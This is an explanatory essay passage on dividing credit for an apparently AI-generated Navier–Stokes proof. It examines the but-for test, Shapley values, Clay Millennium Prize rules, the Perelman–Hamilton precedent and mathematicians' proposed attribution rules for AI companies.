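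Mathematicians usually avoid comparing coauthors' contributions, and most list authors alphabetically regardless of who did the most work. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood, who wrote about a hundred papers together, went further. According to their friend Harald Bohr, they agreed that it didn't matter if one of them had contributed nothing to a paper under both names. Such an agreement can work for two friends who collaborate for decades, but the parties to the Navier–Stokes dispute never agreed to share anything.

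### The but-for test

Lawyers often decide whether someone caused a harm by asking whether it would have happened "but for" what that person did. Under the same test, a contributor deserves some credit if the result would not exist without them.

The test fails when there is a backup. Suppose two people separately set fire to a house, and either fire would have destroyed it. The house would still have burned down if only one of the fires had been set, so neither person passes the test. Some lawyers therefore ask whether an act was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the harm. Both arsonists pass this version, but it doesn't show how to divide the blame between them.

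The but-for test can also credit too many people. Without Buckmaster and Alpöge's work there would have been no rumour, and OpenAI would not have started its search on 1 September. But the same is true of whoever passed the rumour on, and nobody thinks that person deserves a share of the credit for the theorem.

The test also depends on the date you choose. If Tao and Gerko were right that such a result was close anyway, OpenAI passes for September 2026 but may fail for the end of 2027, because someone else might have proved it by then. In that case, its agents mainly made the result come sooner. Someone else would eventually have proved most theorems, which is one reason mathematicians reward whoever proves a theorem first and don't ask how soon the next person would have done it.

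### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley, an American mathematician who later won the Nobel prize in economics, proposed a more refined method in "A Value for n-Person Games" (1953). Under it, contributors join a project one at a time, and each receives the value they add when they join. That value depends on who is already there, so the Shapley value is each contributor's average over all possible orders of joining.

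Write N for the set of n contributors and v(S) for the value that a group S could produce without the others. Contributor i then receives

φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every group S that doesn't include i, and |S| is the number of people in S. The second bracket is what i adds to the group. The first is the fraction of all orders in which exactly that group has joined before i. Shapley proved that this is the only method that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the whole value, interchangeable contributors get equal shares, someone who never adds anything gets nothing, and the shares for two separate projects add up when the projects are combined.

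As a simplified example, suppose that the result needs Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's programme, and that either of two teams, OpenAI or Buckmaster and Alpöge, could have finished it. A group that can produce the result has value 1, and any other group has value 0. The programme and the two teams can join in six orders. In the four where the programme joins after at least one team, it completes the result. In the other two, the programme joins first and the next team completes the result. The programme therefore gets 4/6, or 2/3, of the credit, and each team gets 1/6. Under the but-for test, each team would get nothing, because the other could have replaced it.

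Suppose instead that all three are needed. Whoever joins last completes the result, and each is last in two of the six orders, so each gets 1/3.

The shares depend on these assumptions, and the first is doubtful. OpenAI's final Navier–Stokes proof uses a different mechanism from the programme's cascades, so OpenAI's agents might have succeeded without the programme. The table shows how the shares change with the assumptions.

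| Assumption | Earlier programme | OpenAI | Buckmaster and Alpöge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The programme is needed and either team could finish | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| All three are needed | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Either team could finish with the programme, and OpenAI had an even chance without it | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/6 |
| Either team could succeed without the programme | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The programme's share ranges from zero to two thirds, and the evidence so far doesn't show which row is closest to the truth. The formula is exact, but its input, v, consists of guesses about what people would have done in circumstances that never arose.

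The shares also depend on who counts as a contributor. If Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa enter the first calculation as two people, both of them needed, they get 5/12 each, and their total rises from 2/3 to 5/6 although nobody's work has changed. Their share also rises if more teams could have finished the proof. With nine such teams, and their programme again counted as one contributor, the programme would get 9/10 and each team 1/90. This is reasonable to some extent, since a step that many people could take is worth less than one that few could, but it would give OpenAI the same 1/90 as each of the eight teams that had never tried.

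The illustration leaves out much of what mathematicians care about. It treats the outcome as a single result, but the two teams proved different theorems. For Navier–Stokes alone, Buckmaster and Alpöge would get a share only if they could have finished the proof, which nobody has established. The illustration also ignores difficulty, so a last step that took ten years gets the same credit as one that took an afternoon.

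The real order of events doesn't count either. In two of the six orders, both teams join before the programme exists. If only the historical order counted, the programme would add nothing by itself and the first team to finish would get all the credit, as under the priority rule. Averaging over imaginary orders gives more credit to people who did the groundwork, but it ignores who actually did the work and when.

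### Listing roles

Many scientific journals use CRediT, the Contributor Roles Taxonomy, to describe contributions without measuring them. Amy Brand and colleagues presented it in "Beyond authorship" (2015). Its fourteen roles include conceptualisation, methodology, software, supervision, validation and writing the original draft. One person can have several roles, and several people can share one. Some journals also ask whether a contributor led in a role or supported others.

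A list like this would improve on OpenAI's one-word byline. But the roles Brand and colleagues list suit laboratories better than pure mathematics. The closest role to proving a theorem is "formal analysis", which means analysing a study's data. Mathematicians would want to know who thought of the strategy and who found the estimate that made it work.

CRediT also covers only the people who worked on the paper, so Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa would not appear on OpenAI's list, however much their programme had helped. A prize committee couldn't work out how to split a million dollars from a list of roles alone, because the list doesn't specify how much weight to give supervising relative to validating.

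### When unequal credit is useful

All of these methods assess what people have already contributed. In "Mechanisms for (Mis)allocating Scientific Credit" (2011), the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Sigal Oren studied how credit affects which problems researchers choose. In their model, each researcher knows how important and difficult the problems are, and picks one to get as much credit as possible. If those who solve a problem share its credit equally, too many people may choose the most important one. Kleinberg and Oren proved that a community can correct this by giving some problems more credit than their importance warrants, or by giving some researchers more credit than others for the same success.

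An example with invented numbers shows how. Two mathematicians each have an even chance of solving whichever problem they choose. Problem A is worth 10 and problem B is worth 6. If both choose A, at least one succeeds three times in four, so the expected total is 7.5 and each expects 3.75 in credit. Either would expect only 3 from moving to B, so both stay, even though the expected total would rise to 5 + 3 = 8 if one moved.

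If the first mathematician takes all the credit whenever both solve A, the second gets credit there only if she succeeds and he fails, which is worth 10 × 1/4 = 2.5. She moves to B, and the community gets its 8. Treating B as worth 8 would have the same effect, because she would expect 4 from it.

The unequal rule works because it gives the second mathematician credit for A equal to what she adds, 7.5 − 5 = 2.5. If the rule applied to Navier–Stokes, a late entrant who expected a rival to succeed could gain little credit and would do better to work on something else.

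The rule might not have discouraged OpenAI, though. In Kleinberg and Oren's model, researchers can work on only one problem and care only about credit, while OpenAI could try every open Millennium problem at once and wanted to test its model. A rule that favours whoever started first would also let someone reserve a famous problem by announcing an interest in it. Kleinberg and Oren's theorem shows that unfair credit can make a community more productive, but it doesn't show what the person who loses out deserves.

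### Clay's rules

For the prize itself, only Clay can decide. According to the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), which its board approved in September 2018, Clay may award a prize only if:

- a qualifying outlet has published a complete solution;
- at least two years have passed since then;
- mathematicians around the world generally accept the solution;
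- it answers the questions in the official description of the problem.

A qualifying outlet is normally a refereed mathematics journal of worldwide repute, with named editors and a proper process for finding expert referees. OpenAI's own website doesn't qualify. Clay can relax these conditions if experts advise it that a published solution is likely to be correct, and a Lean proof should make that advice easy to obtain. The two-year wait would still apply, so even if Clay treated 8 September 2026 as the date of publication, it could not award the prize before September 2028. If a journal published the proof in 2027, the earliest award would be in 2029. Clay would then have to appoint a committee of at least three people, including two experts in the field, with no fixed deadline.

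Nobody applies for a Millennium Prize. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, a web page that still gives the 2018 rules as current, says that Clay doesn't accept solutions sent to it directly or respond to requests that it recognise a solution. OpenAI wrote, "We do not intend to claim the Millennium Prize for this result", but there is no procedure for claiming it. OpenAI can still turn the money down, or make an award less likely by never sending the manuscript to a journal. Altman's offer to suggest Buckmaster and Alpöge for the prize also meant very little, since Clay doesn't respond to such requests.

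The prize is also small compared with the cost of the search, which Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) puts at $10 million or more. OpenAI has kept its claim to the recognition that comes with solving the problem. Arthur Jaffe, who co-founded the Clay institute, never thought the money was the main attraction. "If you solve one of these problems, you become immortal," he told Harvard Magazine, adding that the solver's name would still be in mathematics books in 500 years.

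### Who could receive the prize

Under Clay's rules, "any person" may be eligible, except serving members of its boards and others with certain ties to the institute. The word "person" excludes a model. A company can count as a person in law, but the rules also provide for payment to solvers' heirs, which suggests that the drafters had human beings in mind. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) describes the proof as the joint work of mathematicians and AI models. If so, some of OpenAI's staff might be eligible, but Clay would first need to know who they are and what they did.

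Clay may give the whole prize to one person, divide it among several solvers or give it to nobody. It has no formula for dividing the prize, but it promises to give "special attention" to whether a solution "depends crucially on insights published prior to the solution under consideration". If it does, Clay may mention the earlier work in the citation, recommend that its author share the award, or both.

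Four days after OpenAI's announcement, the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted this provision and imagined the prize going to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, because their programme had led to the success and Clay couldn't give the prize to an AI. The provision doesn't quite support this, because it lets Clay include someone in an award for earlier work, which implies that there is also a solver to receive it. Clay has sole authority to interpret and change its rules, so it could still give them the prize, but it would be treating them as the solvers of a problem they hadn't solved.

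They would also have to meet the crucial dependence condition, which is close to a but-for test. Their published papers are early enough, but the final Navier–Stokes proof contains no cascade, so Clay would need evidence that the agents relied on the programme to find the proof. The agents' messages might provide that evidence, especially those from the hours after OpenAI gave them the Euler proof.

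Buckmaster and Alpöge have a weaker claim under this provision, which covers only published insights, because they released their papers after OpenAI had its proof. Their private drafts would not count even if somebody showed that the drafts had helped the model. Clay could instead treat the pair as joint solvers, but only if they had supplied part of the Navier–Stokes proof.

A journal might publish Lei and Ren's two papers while OpenAI's manuscript stays on the company's website. If Clay regarded those papers as a complete solution, OpenAI's work would count as the earlier insights on which the published solution depends. It would be absurd to give Lei and Ren the prize for explaining the proof and OpenAI a mention in the citation, but this could happen because Clay's procedure relies heavily on the discoverer wanting to publish.

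Clay can also decline to award a prize if it can't settle who deserves it. The rules list correctness and attribution as separate grounds for making no award, and a Lean check removes only the first. If new information emerged, Clay could reconsider after another two years. Clay may be unable to settle the attribution without records that only OpenAI holds, which gives the company some power over the outcome.

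Outsiders may never learn how Clay reasons about these questions. It keeps its deliberations confidential for fifty years unless its board and scientific advisers agree to release them, and it does not explain its decisions to the people whose solutions it has judged. If it divided the prize, mathematicians would see the shares and the citation but probably not the reasons for them.

### What Clay has said so far

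Three days after OpenAI published the proof, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) welcomed the news that the problem had "apparently been settled". It referred readers to the rules for "assigning credit" and called the process "deliberately unhurried". 科学なるほど新聞's Japanese explainer *ミレニアム懸賞問題とは？* (2026) reports that by November Clay had moved Navier–Stokes to a category called "Active", separate from the unsolved problems.

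The Clay Mathematics Institute published its latest statement, *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), on 4 December, after the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It acknowledges that the rules date from a time when computers and formal checking were much less developed, but says their principles remain valid. These concern "both correctness and the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". Clay has not changed the two-year wait, and neither statement names anyone as the solver of Navier–Stokes or addresses whether a company can win.

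The remark about understanding goes a little beyond the rules, which list articles and books by independent researchers, conferences, awards and any other sign of consensus as evidence of general acceptance. Mathematicians could accept a Lean-checked theorem on all of these grounds without understanding the proof. Clay now seems to expect that they will understand it. This is close to what De Toffoli and Duede want, though Clay makes it a condition for paying the prize and not for calling the problem solved. Lei and Ren's papers should help the Navier–Stokes proof meet that condition well within two years.

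### Perelman and Hamilton

Clay has awarded only one Millennium Prize, and that award also led to a dispute about earlier work. In 1982 the mathematician Richard Hamilton introduced the Ricci flow, an equation that gradually evens out the curvature of a space, much as heat spreads through a metal bar. He hoped to prove the Poincaré conjecture by using the flow to turn a complicated three-dimensional space into a recognisable one, but parts of the space could pinch off and become singular before the flow had finished. Perelman showed how to control these singularities, cut them out and continue the flow.

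Clay awarded Perelman the prize in 2010, more than seven years after he posted his first paper in 2002 (Naru News, *What are the Millennium Prize Problems?*, 2026). He never submitted his papers to a journal, though the experts who wrote out the details published theirs, so an author who isn't interested in publishing can still receive the prize.

Perelman turned the money down. He objected that Clay had not given the prize to Hamilton as well, Daily Baltic reports. He told the Russian news agency Interfax in 2010 that he considered the decision unjust and Hamilton's contribution no smaller than his own. The Shapley value would split the credit equally between them if neither could have achieved anything without the other. Clay could have included Hamilton, because its rules at the time already had a similar provision about earlier insights. Its announcement described Hamilton's work but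 gave the award to Perelman alone.

This is an awkward precedent for Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Perelman's proof uses Hamilton's equation throughout, while OpenAI's agents replaced the cascade with a single vortex. Clay described Hamilton's work but gave him no money, so it would be hard to justify giving Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa money for Navier–Stokes unless the agents' messages show a much closer dependence on their work. Clay may have come to regret how it treated Hamilton, but even under a more generous policy, his claim would be stronger than theirs. A mention in the citation would suit their case better. Clay could also honour their programme with its Research Award, which it has already given for breakthroughs in the field around Navier–Stokes, without crediting them with solving the Millennium problem.

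The two refusals have little in common. Perelman gave up a million dollars that he could have used, partly because somebody else had been left out. OpenAI turned down less than its computing bill, and its announcement didn't mention Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa. If the Navier–Stokes prize also goes uncollected, Clay could do what it did with Perelman's money, which went towards a post for young mathematicians at the Institut Henri Poincaré in Paris.

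## Attribution rules proposed by mathematicians, and later AI proofs

Clay's rules apply only to its own prizes. Since June 2026, several groups of mathematicians have proposed broader rules for how AI companies and individual authors should cite earlier work and report who did what. These rules are voluntary for companies, but OpenAI adopted some in October.

### The Leiden Declaration

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* appeared on 2 June 2026, three months before the Navier–Stokes proof. It grew out of a conference at Leiden University, and its sixteen drafters include Bryna Kra and Michael Harris of Columbia University, who writes the newsletter Silicon Reckoner. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it. According to a list of responses kept by National Taiwan University, the journal *Nature* also supported it, while the European Mathematical Society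 withheld formal endorsement but wanted the discussion to continue. The declaration's *Signatories* page lists 4,487 names.

The drafters hold that credit belongs to people and "should not be given to automated systems". They make human authors solely responsible for a paper's correctness and for "the completeness and accuracy of citations to relevant prior work". Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to name people who could take responsibility for the Navier–Stokes manuscript's theorem and its sixteen references.

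It is less clear what those people would get credit for. The drafters write that AI "may obscure, but does not replace, the collective human labor behind a result". That is true of the Navier–Stokes proof, since the model learned from other people's papers, but OpenAI's staff didn't devise the vortex. The declaration allows for nobody to be credited with the vortex, because it asks authors to disclose AI use in a separate section.

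The drafters also want authors to make a "proactive effort" to find and credit the sources that made a result possible, because AI tools are known to do this badly. Authors who can't trace an idea satisfactorily should say so in the paper. This rule would cover a company that doesn't know what its model learned in training. Besides citing Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, OpenAI would have had to say that it couldn't tell whether the model had drawn on their papers. Readers would have learned more from that statement than from a citation alone, which doesn't show whether a paper was a source or only contains a similar result.

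The drafters want mathematicians to keep publishing in peer-reviewed outlets and to use press releases and blog posts only as supplements. They feared that companies' announcements would undervalue earlier human work. One example came in August, when OpenAI said in a press release that the problems it had solved had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

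The drafters ask that collaborations between mathematicians and companies meet at least the standards they expect of colleagues. They also want companies to let employees speak openly about their employer's policies and priorities. If OpenAI's mathematicians had that freedom, they could help settle who contributed what to the Navier–Stokes proof.

### The Fields medallists' declaration

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 Fields medallists, including Tao, Pierre Deligne and Peter Scholze, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They object to companies using famous problems as a benchmark for their models. They also complain that companies often announce solutions "in a rush", with no time to cite relevant earlier work, and that this raises "severe attribution and plagiarism questions". A note in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of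 AI in Mathematics”* (2026) records that more than 7,000 people had signed it by 18 September.

The medallists set no rules for who should sign a paper, what a company should disclose or how long it should wait before an announcement, so OpenAI could have endorsed their text without changing anything about the Navier–Stokes release.

Their complaint about haste also applies to Buckmaster and Alpöge, who rushed out papers they would have liked to rewrite. But one of those papers named Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa in its title, so haste is a poor excuse for missing citations, especially for a company whose agents can search the literature in parallel.

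The medallists also write of "AI-conceived ideas", which they think would never come fully alive without mathematicians to develop them. They evidently accept that a model can have an idea, while the Leiden drafters emphasise the human labour behind it. The difference affects how people describe a proof like OpenAI's, but it needn't change what its authors must disclose.

### The advisory group's rules for AI companies

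On 21 September OpenAI announced that the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof had solved more than 100 other long-standing problems. The company said in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that it was consulting outside mathematicians about how to release the solutions. OpenAI had first approached some of them about an advisory board of its own, but they instead formed AGMAI, an independent group of nine that includes Timothy Gowers, Melanie Matchett Wood and the physicist Edward Witten.

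Another member, the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, had signed the September declaration. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) traces the group's origin to OpenAI's response to that declaration. He writes that the members are unpaid and have signed nothing that limits what they can say in public, apart from ordinary confidentiality.

The group asked mathematicians for advice and received more than 600 replies. It then published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, which opens by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. If a company has significant results anyway, the group wants it to release them responsibly and as soon as possible. When a mathematician fully understands a proof, that person should post it, submit it to a journal and give talks, as usual. For proofs that nobody understands yet, the company should:

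- search the literature for related ideas and cite the papers that introduced them, even if the model found the ideas independently;
- publish the model's name, the prompts, at least a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost;
- explain how it came to use AI on that particular problem;
- for a large batch, explain how it chose the problems and how many of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve;
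- put the papers in a repository that no AI company controls and that records later changes.

The citation rule is the most useful of these for Navier–Stokes, because it requires a citation no matter how the agents got an idea. The group also says a company must attribute ideas as well as it can, even if language models are bad at attribution. The rule about the choice of problem would have required OpenAI to disclose the rumour, and OpenAI did disclose it.

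These rules don't specify whose name should go on a paper that nobody understands, so a company could follow all of them and still list "OpenAI" as the author. The Leiden document requires human authors but doesn't call for disclosure of the prompts. A company that followed both documents would disclose much more than one that followed either alone.

Neither set of rules deals with a company that starts work because it has heard that somebody else is close to a solution. If OpenAI had stopped testing advanced problems on unreleased models, it would not have run the September search. But it could have run a similar search with a released model, which the advisory group's opening request would not have covered.

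### Two reports from October

The Academy for the Mathematical Sciences, a British body, published a report at the end of October. Its summary, which Tao reproduces in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world* (2026), lists research assessment and publication among the profession's priorities but contains no rule on citations or authors' names. Assessment matters in Britain because the government uses it to distribute some of the universities' research money.

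The Academy expects people to remain essential for "identifying promising questions" and "providing key ideas", among other things. In the Navier–Stokes case, those people would be Fefferman, who formulated the question, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, who had ideas about how to answer it. But OpenAI's agents found the oscillating pulses and worked out how to fit them to the vortex, which casts doubt on the Academy's prediction.

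Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard on 22 and 23 October. Their *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (Harvard CMSA, 2026) suggests that large groups list each participant's role, as laboratories do. Where the roles aren't distinct, it says the authors should together understand the paper in detail and take responsibility for its claims, even if the proof has been formally checked. OpenAI's team could have published the Navier–Stokes proof with a list of roles, but it could hardly have met the second standard in September, because it had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics.

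The participants also want mathematicians to stop giving most of the credit to the first proof of a result, particularly when people can get the argument from AI "with relatively little work". This proposal fits badly with the Leiden drafters' view that mathematicians judge merit by attributing discoveries to specific authors. Etingof and Gerovitch are closer to the Harvard group and want the profession to give up an "ownership culture" centred on priority and publication records.

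The phrase "relatively little work" is hard to apply to a model that only its owner can use. Once OpenAI releases such a model, everyone can easily produce a proof that no outsider could have produced before. A committee would then have to decide whether the first proof loses some of its credit. It shouldn't if credit is for what somebody did at the time, but the committee could fairly give less credit for the next theorem of the same kind.

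Another Harvard recommendation is that new explanations of a theorem should cite earlier explanations, but papers that merely use the theorem should cite whatever source will help the reader most. A paper that uses the Navier–Stokes blow-up could then cite Lei and Ren and leave out OpenAI's manuscript. Readers would get a better explanation, but citation counts would no longer show who had proved the theorem. Authors can easily avoid this problem by citing both.

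The Harvard group also wants mathematicians to value independent proofs and partial progress, even when an AI result overlaps with them. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, tells a story about learning that also illustrates why. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and began with the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have differences 7, 19, 37 and 61, which in turn have differences 12, 18 and 24, and the next row is 6, 6. He found by experiment that the nth powers always lead to a constant row of n!, which for cubes is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. He didn't prove Fermat's theorem, and others had long known about difference sequences, but he understood the subject much better when he met it later. Somebody who was partway to a theorem when a model proved it has gained the same kind of expertise, and an employer has good reason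 to value it.

### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company sorted them into 372 groups and had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each group corresponds to one solved problem, the model solved about one in eleven.

People did far less for these results than for Navier–Stokes. Most came from a single prompt to a single agent, Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI estimates that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The staff had no groups of agents to redirect and few ideas to carry between agents, so they contributed mainly by choosing the problems. OpenAI's argument that human names would misrepresent its papers is therefore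 stronger for these results than it was in September.

The table compares the two releases with the advisory group's requests, which came between them.

| Request | Navier–Stokes, September | October release |
|---|---|---|
| Cite related ideas | Closest earlier papers missing, added within two days | Calegari finds the attribution unacceptable; OpenAI promises to improve |
| Publish the prompts | Offered privately to Buckmaster and Alpöge | Not among the details listed in the announcement |
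| Summarise the reasoning | General account of the search | Ten summaries |
| Give time and cost | 88 hours and token counts | Estimates of computing |
| Report failed attempts | All open Millennium problems tried | Statistics on attempted problems |
| Use an independent repository | OpenAI's own website | OpenAI's own collection on GitHub, a code-sharing site |

OpenAI changed its conduct after September. It consulted mathematicians before publishing, disclosed how often it had tried the model, and set up a procedure for revising papers and citing them. It also promised money for workshops on understanding major AI results. Most of the new disclosures were figures the company already had. It made less progress on citations, which require expert work, and it kept testing unreleased models on advanced problems. The announcement still lists only "OpenAI" as its author.

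Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, thinks the October papers contain "some tremendous ideas", but he complains about their attribution, calls them "atrociously written" and says some are wrong. OpenAI released Lean versions of many of the proofs, but not all. Calegari's complaint about attribution carries some weight because he is not hostile to the technology, and he describes the release as a watershed in the history of mathematics. OpenAI came close to conceding the point when it committed to better citations in future releases.

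OpenAI may owe credit for problems as well as for proofs. Calegari quotes Hugo Duminil-Copin's lament that the company claimed in its release to settle every major open problem he had ever mentioned in public, "whether in a talk, a lecture, an article, or even a grant proposal". A mathematician who formulates a good problem has contributed something, and a paper that solves it should say where the problem came from. This is easy for a named conjecture, but to credit a question raised in a lecture, OpenAI would need to have recorded how each problem got onto its list of 4,000. The advisory group's request that the company explain how it chose its problems therefore also concerns credit.

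The release divided mathematicians. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's advisers as calling the release "the beginning, not the completion". The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) was much harsher. *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* (Howlett) reports that its founders launched it in the week of the Navier–Stokes announcement but had begun planning it earlier. In its statement on the October papers, AHM (2026) accuses OpenAI of using the advisory group for legitimacy while ignoring the group's central request, and calls the release "a demonstration of power" rather than of scholarship. It urges mathematicians to stop working with the company.

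The association is right that OpenAI ignored the request to stop, but a boycott might not improve attribution. OpenAI says it drew on the group's advice, and it disclosed more in October than it had in September. Without advice from mathematicians, the company would probably have published the same papers with less information about them. The case for a boycott would be stronger if OpenAI's next release repeated the citation faults it has promised to correct.

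### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge, a mathematician outside OpenAI, announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, so readers have a person to question. But announcing a proof isn't the same as being its author. Under the Leiden rules, the human authors would have to take responsibility for the argument and its references, and state what the AI had done.

People already describe the model's role in different ways. De Toffoli and Duede write of "an AI proof". *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026), a draft plan for mathematics in the Netherlands, gives the Riemann hypothesis, Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, and the Navier–Stokes problem both with and without a force as examples of problems resolved "with substantial help from AI systems".

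"An AI proof" leaves out any people who worked on it, while "substantial help" suggests that people did most of the work. The second phrase is wrong for the forced Navier–Stokes proof, where the agents found the argument and people helped them, but it could be accurate for another problem on the list. Readers need a statement of roles, as the Harvard group suggests, to know what Alpöge, any collaborators and the model each did for the Riemann proof.

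Earlier work is a bigger issue for the Riemann hypothesis than it was for Navier–Stokes. Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859, and mathematicians have since published a great many partial results and equivalent statements, so any proof has a good chance of resembling something already published. The advisory group's rule would require an AI company that released a proof to search for similar earlier work and cite it, even if the model had worked everything out independently.

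A Lean version can help with part of this search. Lean requires the code to contain or import everything the proof relies on, so a program can list every earlier theorem in the chain. But the list may not include the names of the people who proved them. And if a model took a paper's plan but proved every step differently, the plan's author wouldn't appear in the code.

Alpöge's own record on citation is mixed. He and his co-authors credited Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa generously in September, but did not cite OpenAI's Euler manuscript in their November paper. Mathematicians should check the references in the Riemann proof as closely as they checked OpenAI's.

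### Whether strict rules would delay results

Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, in a reply published by Proofs and Prompts, predicts that the Fields medallists' objections "will not age well". He points out that mathematicians have changed their minds before about what counts as a valid proof. He writes that it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret an AI proof, but that the same is true of some human proofs. This reasonably answers the worry about understanding but not the complaint about attribution, since mathematicians could interpret the proof faster if the paper identified the earlier ideas it resembles.

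OpenAI defends testing its internal models on mathematics as a way to develop better tools for scientists, and says it is working to release the model behind the October papers. That is a reason to run the tests, but it doesn't explain why the papers cite earlier work badly.

Bachman makes a more radical objection in *The Leiden Declaration*. If mathematical knowledge belongs to humanity, then AI systems built on all of it may add to it faster, and the loss of individual credit "may just be the price to pay". The declaration itself instead asks mathematicians to consider whether preserving their values "may be worth a delay in obtaining results".

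Bachman's argument would be strong if proper citation delayed results by years. If a specialist needed a week (an invented figure) to check the citations for each of the 372 groups of October papers, one person would need about seven years. Fifty people could finish in under eight weeks, and OpenAI could afford to pay them. Waiting for peer review would take much longer. Refusing to test advanced problems on internal models would delay some results until OpenAI released those models or someone else found the results.

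Instead of waiting eight weeks, a company could publish at once, mark the citations as unchecked and correct them in a repository that records every change. The advisory group already accepts something similar for Lean. If a formal version would take too long, the group says the paper should state how much of it a computer has checked.

Provisional citations have a drawback, because most people read about a result on the day of its release. When the Navier–Stokes proof was released, Quanta Magazine and Scientific American named the two Spanish mathematicians that same day, although OpenAI's manuscript didn't. Reporters can find the missing names for one famous theorem but not for 722 papers at once, so the earlier authors would depend on later corrections that few people read.

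Mathematicians can follow Calegari's advice to concentrate on their own hiring and publishing whatever companies do. Although a university can't make OpenAI cite anyone, it can ask specialists which mathematicians' ideas a theorem resembles before it decides whom to hire. If it does, a missing reference in a company's paper will do less harm to someone like Martínez-Zoroa.

His advice works best for people specialists already know. A doctoral student with one obscure paper may not notice when her idea appears uncited in an AI proof, and she may have no expert to speak for her. She needs the company to search the literature before it publishes the proof.
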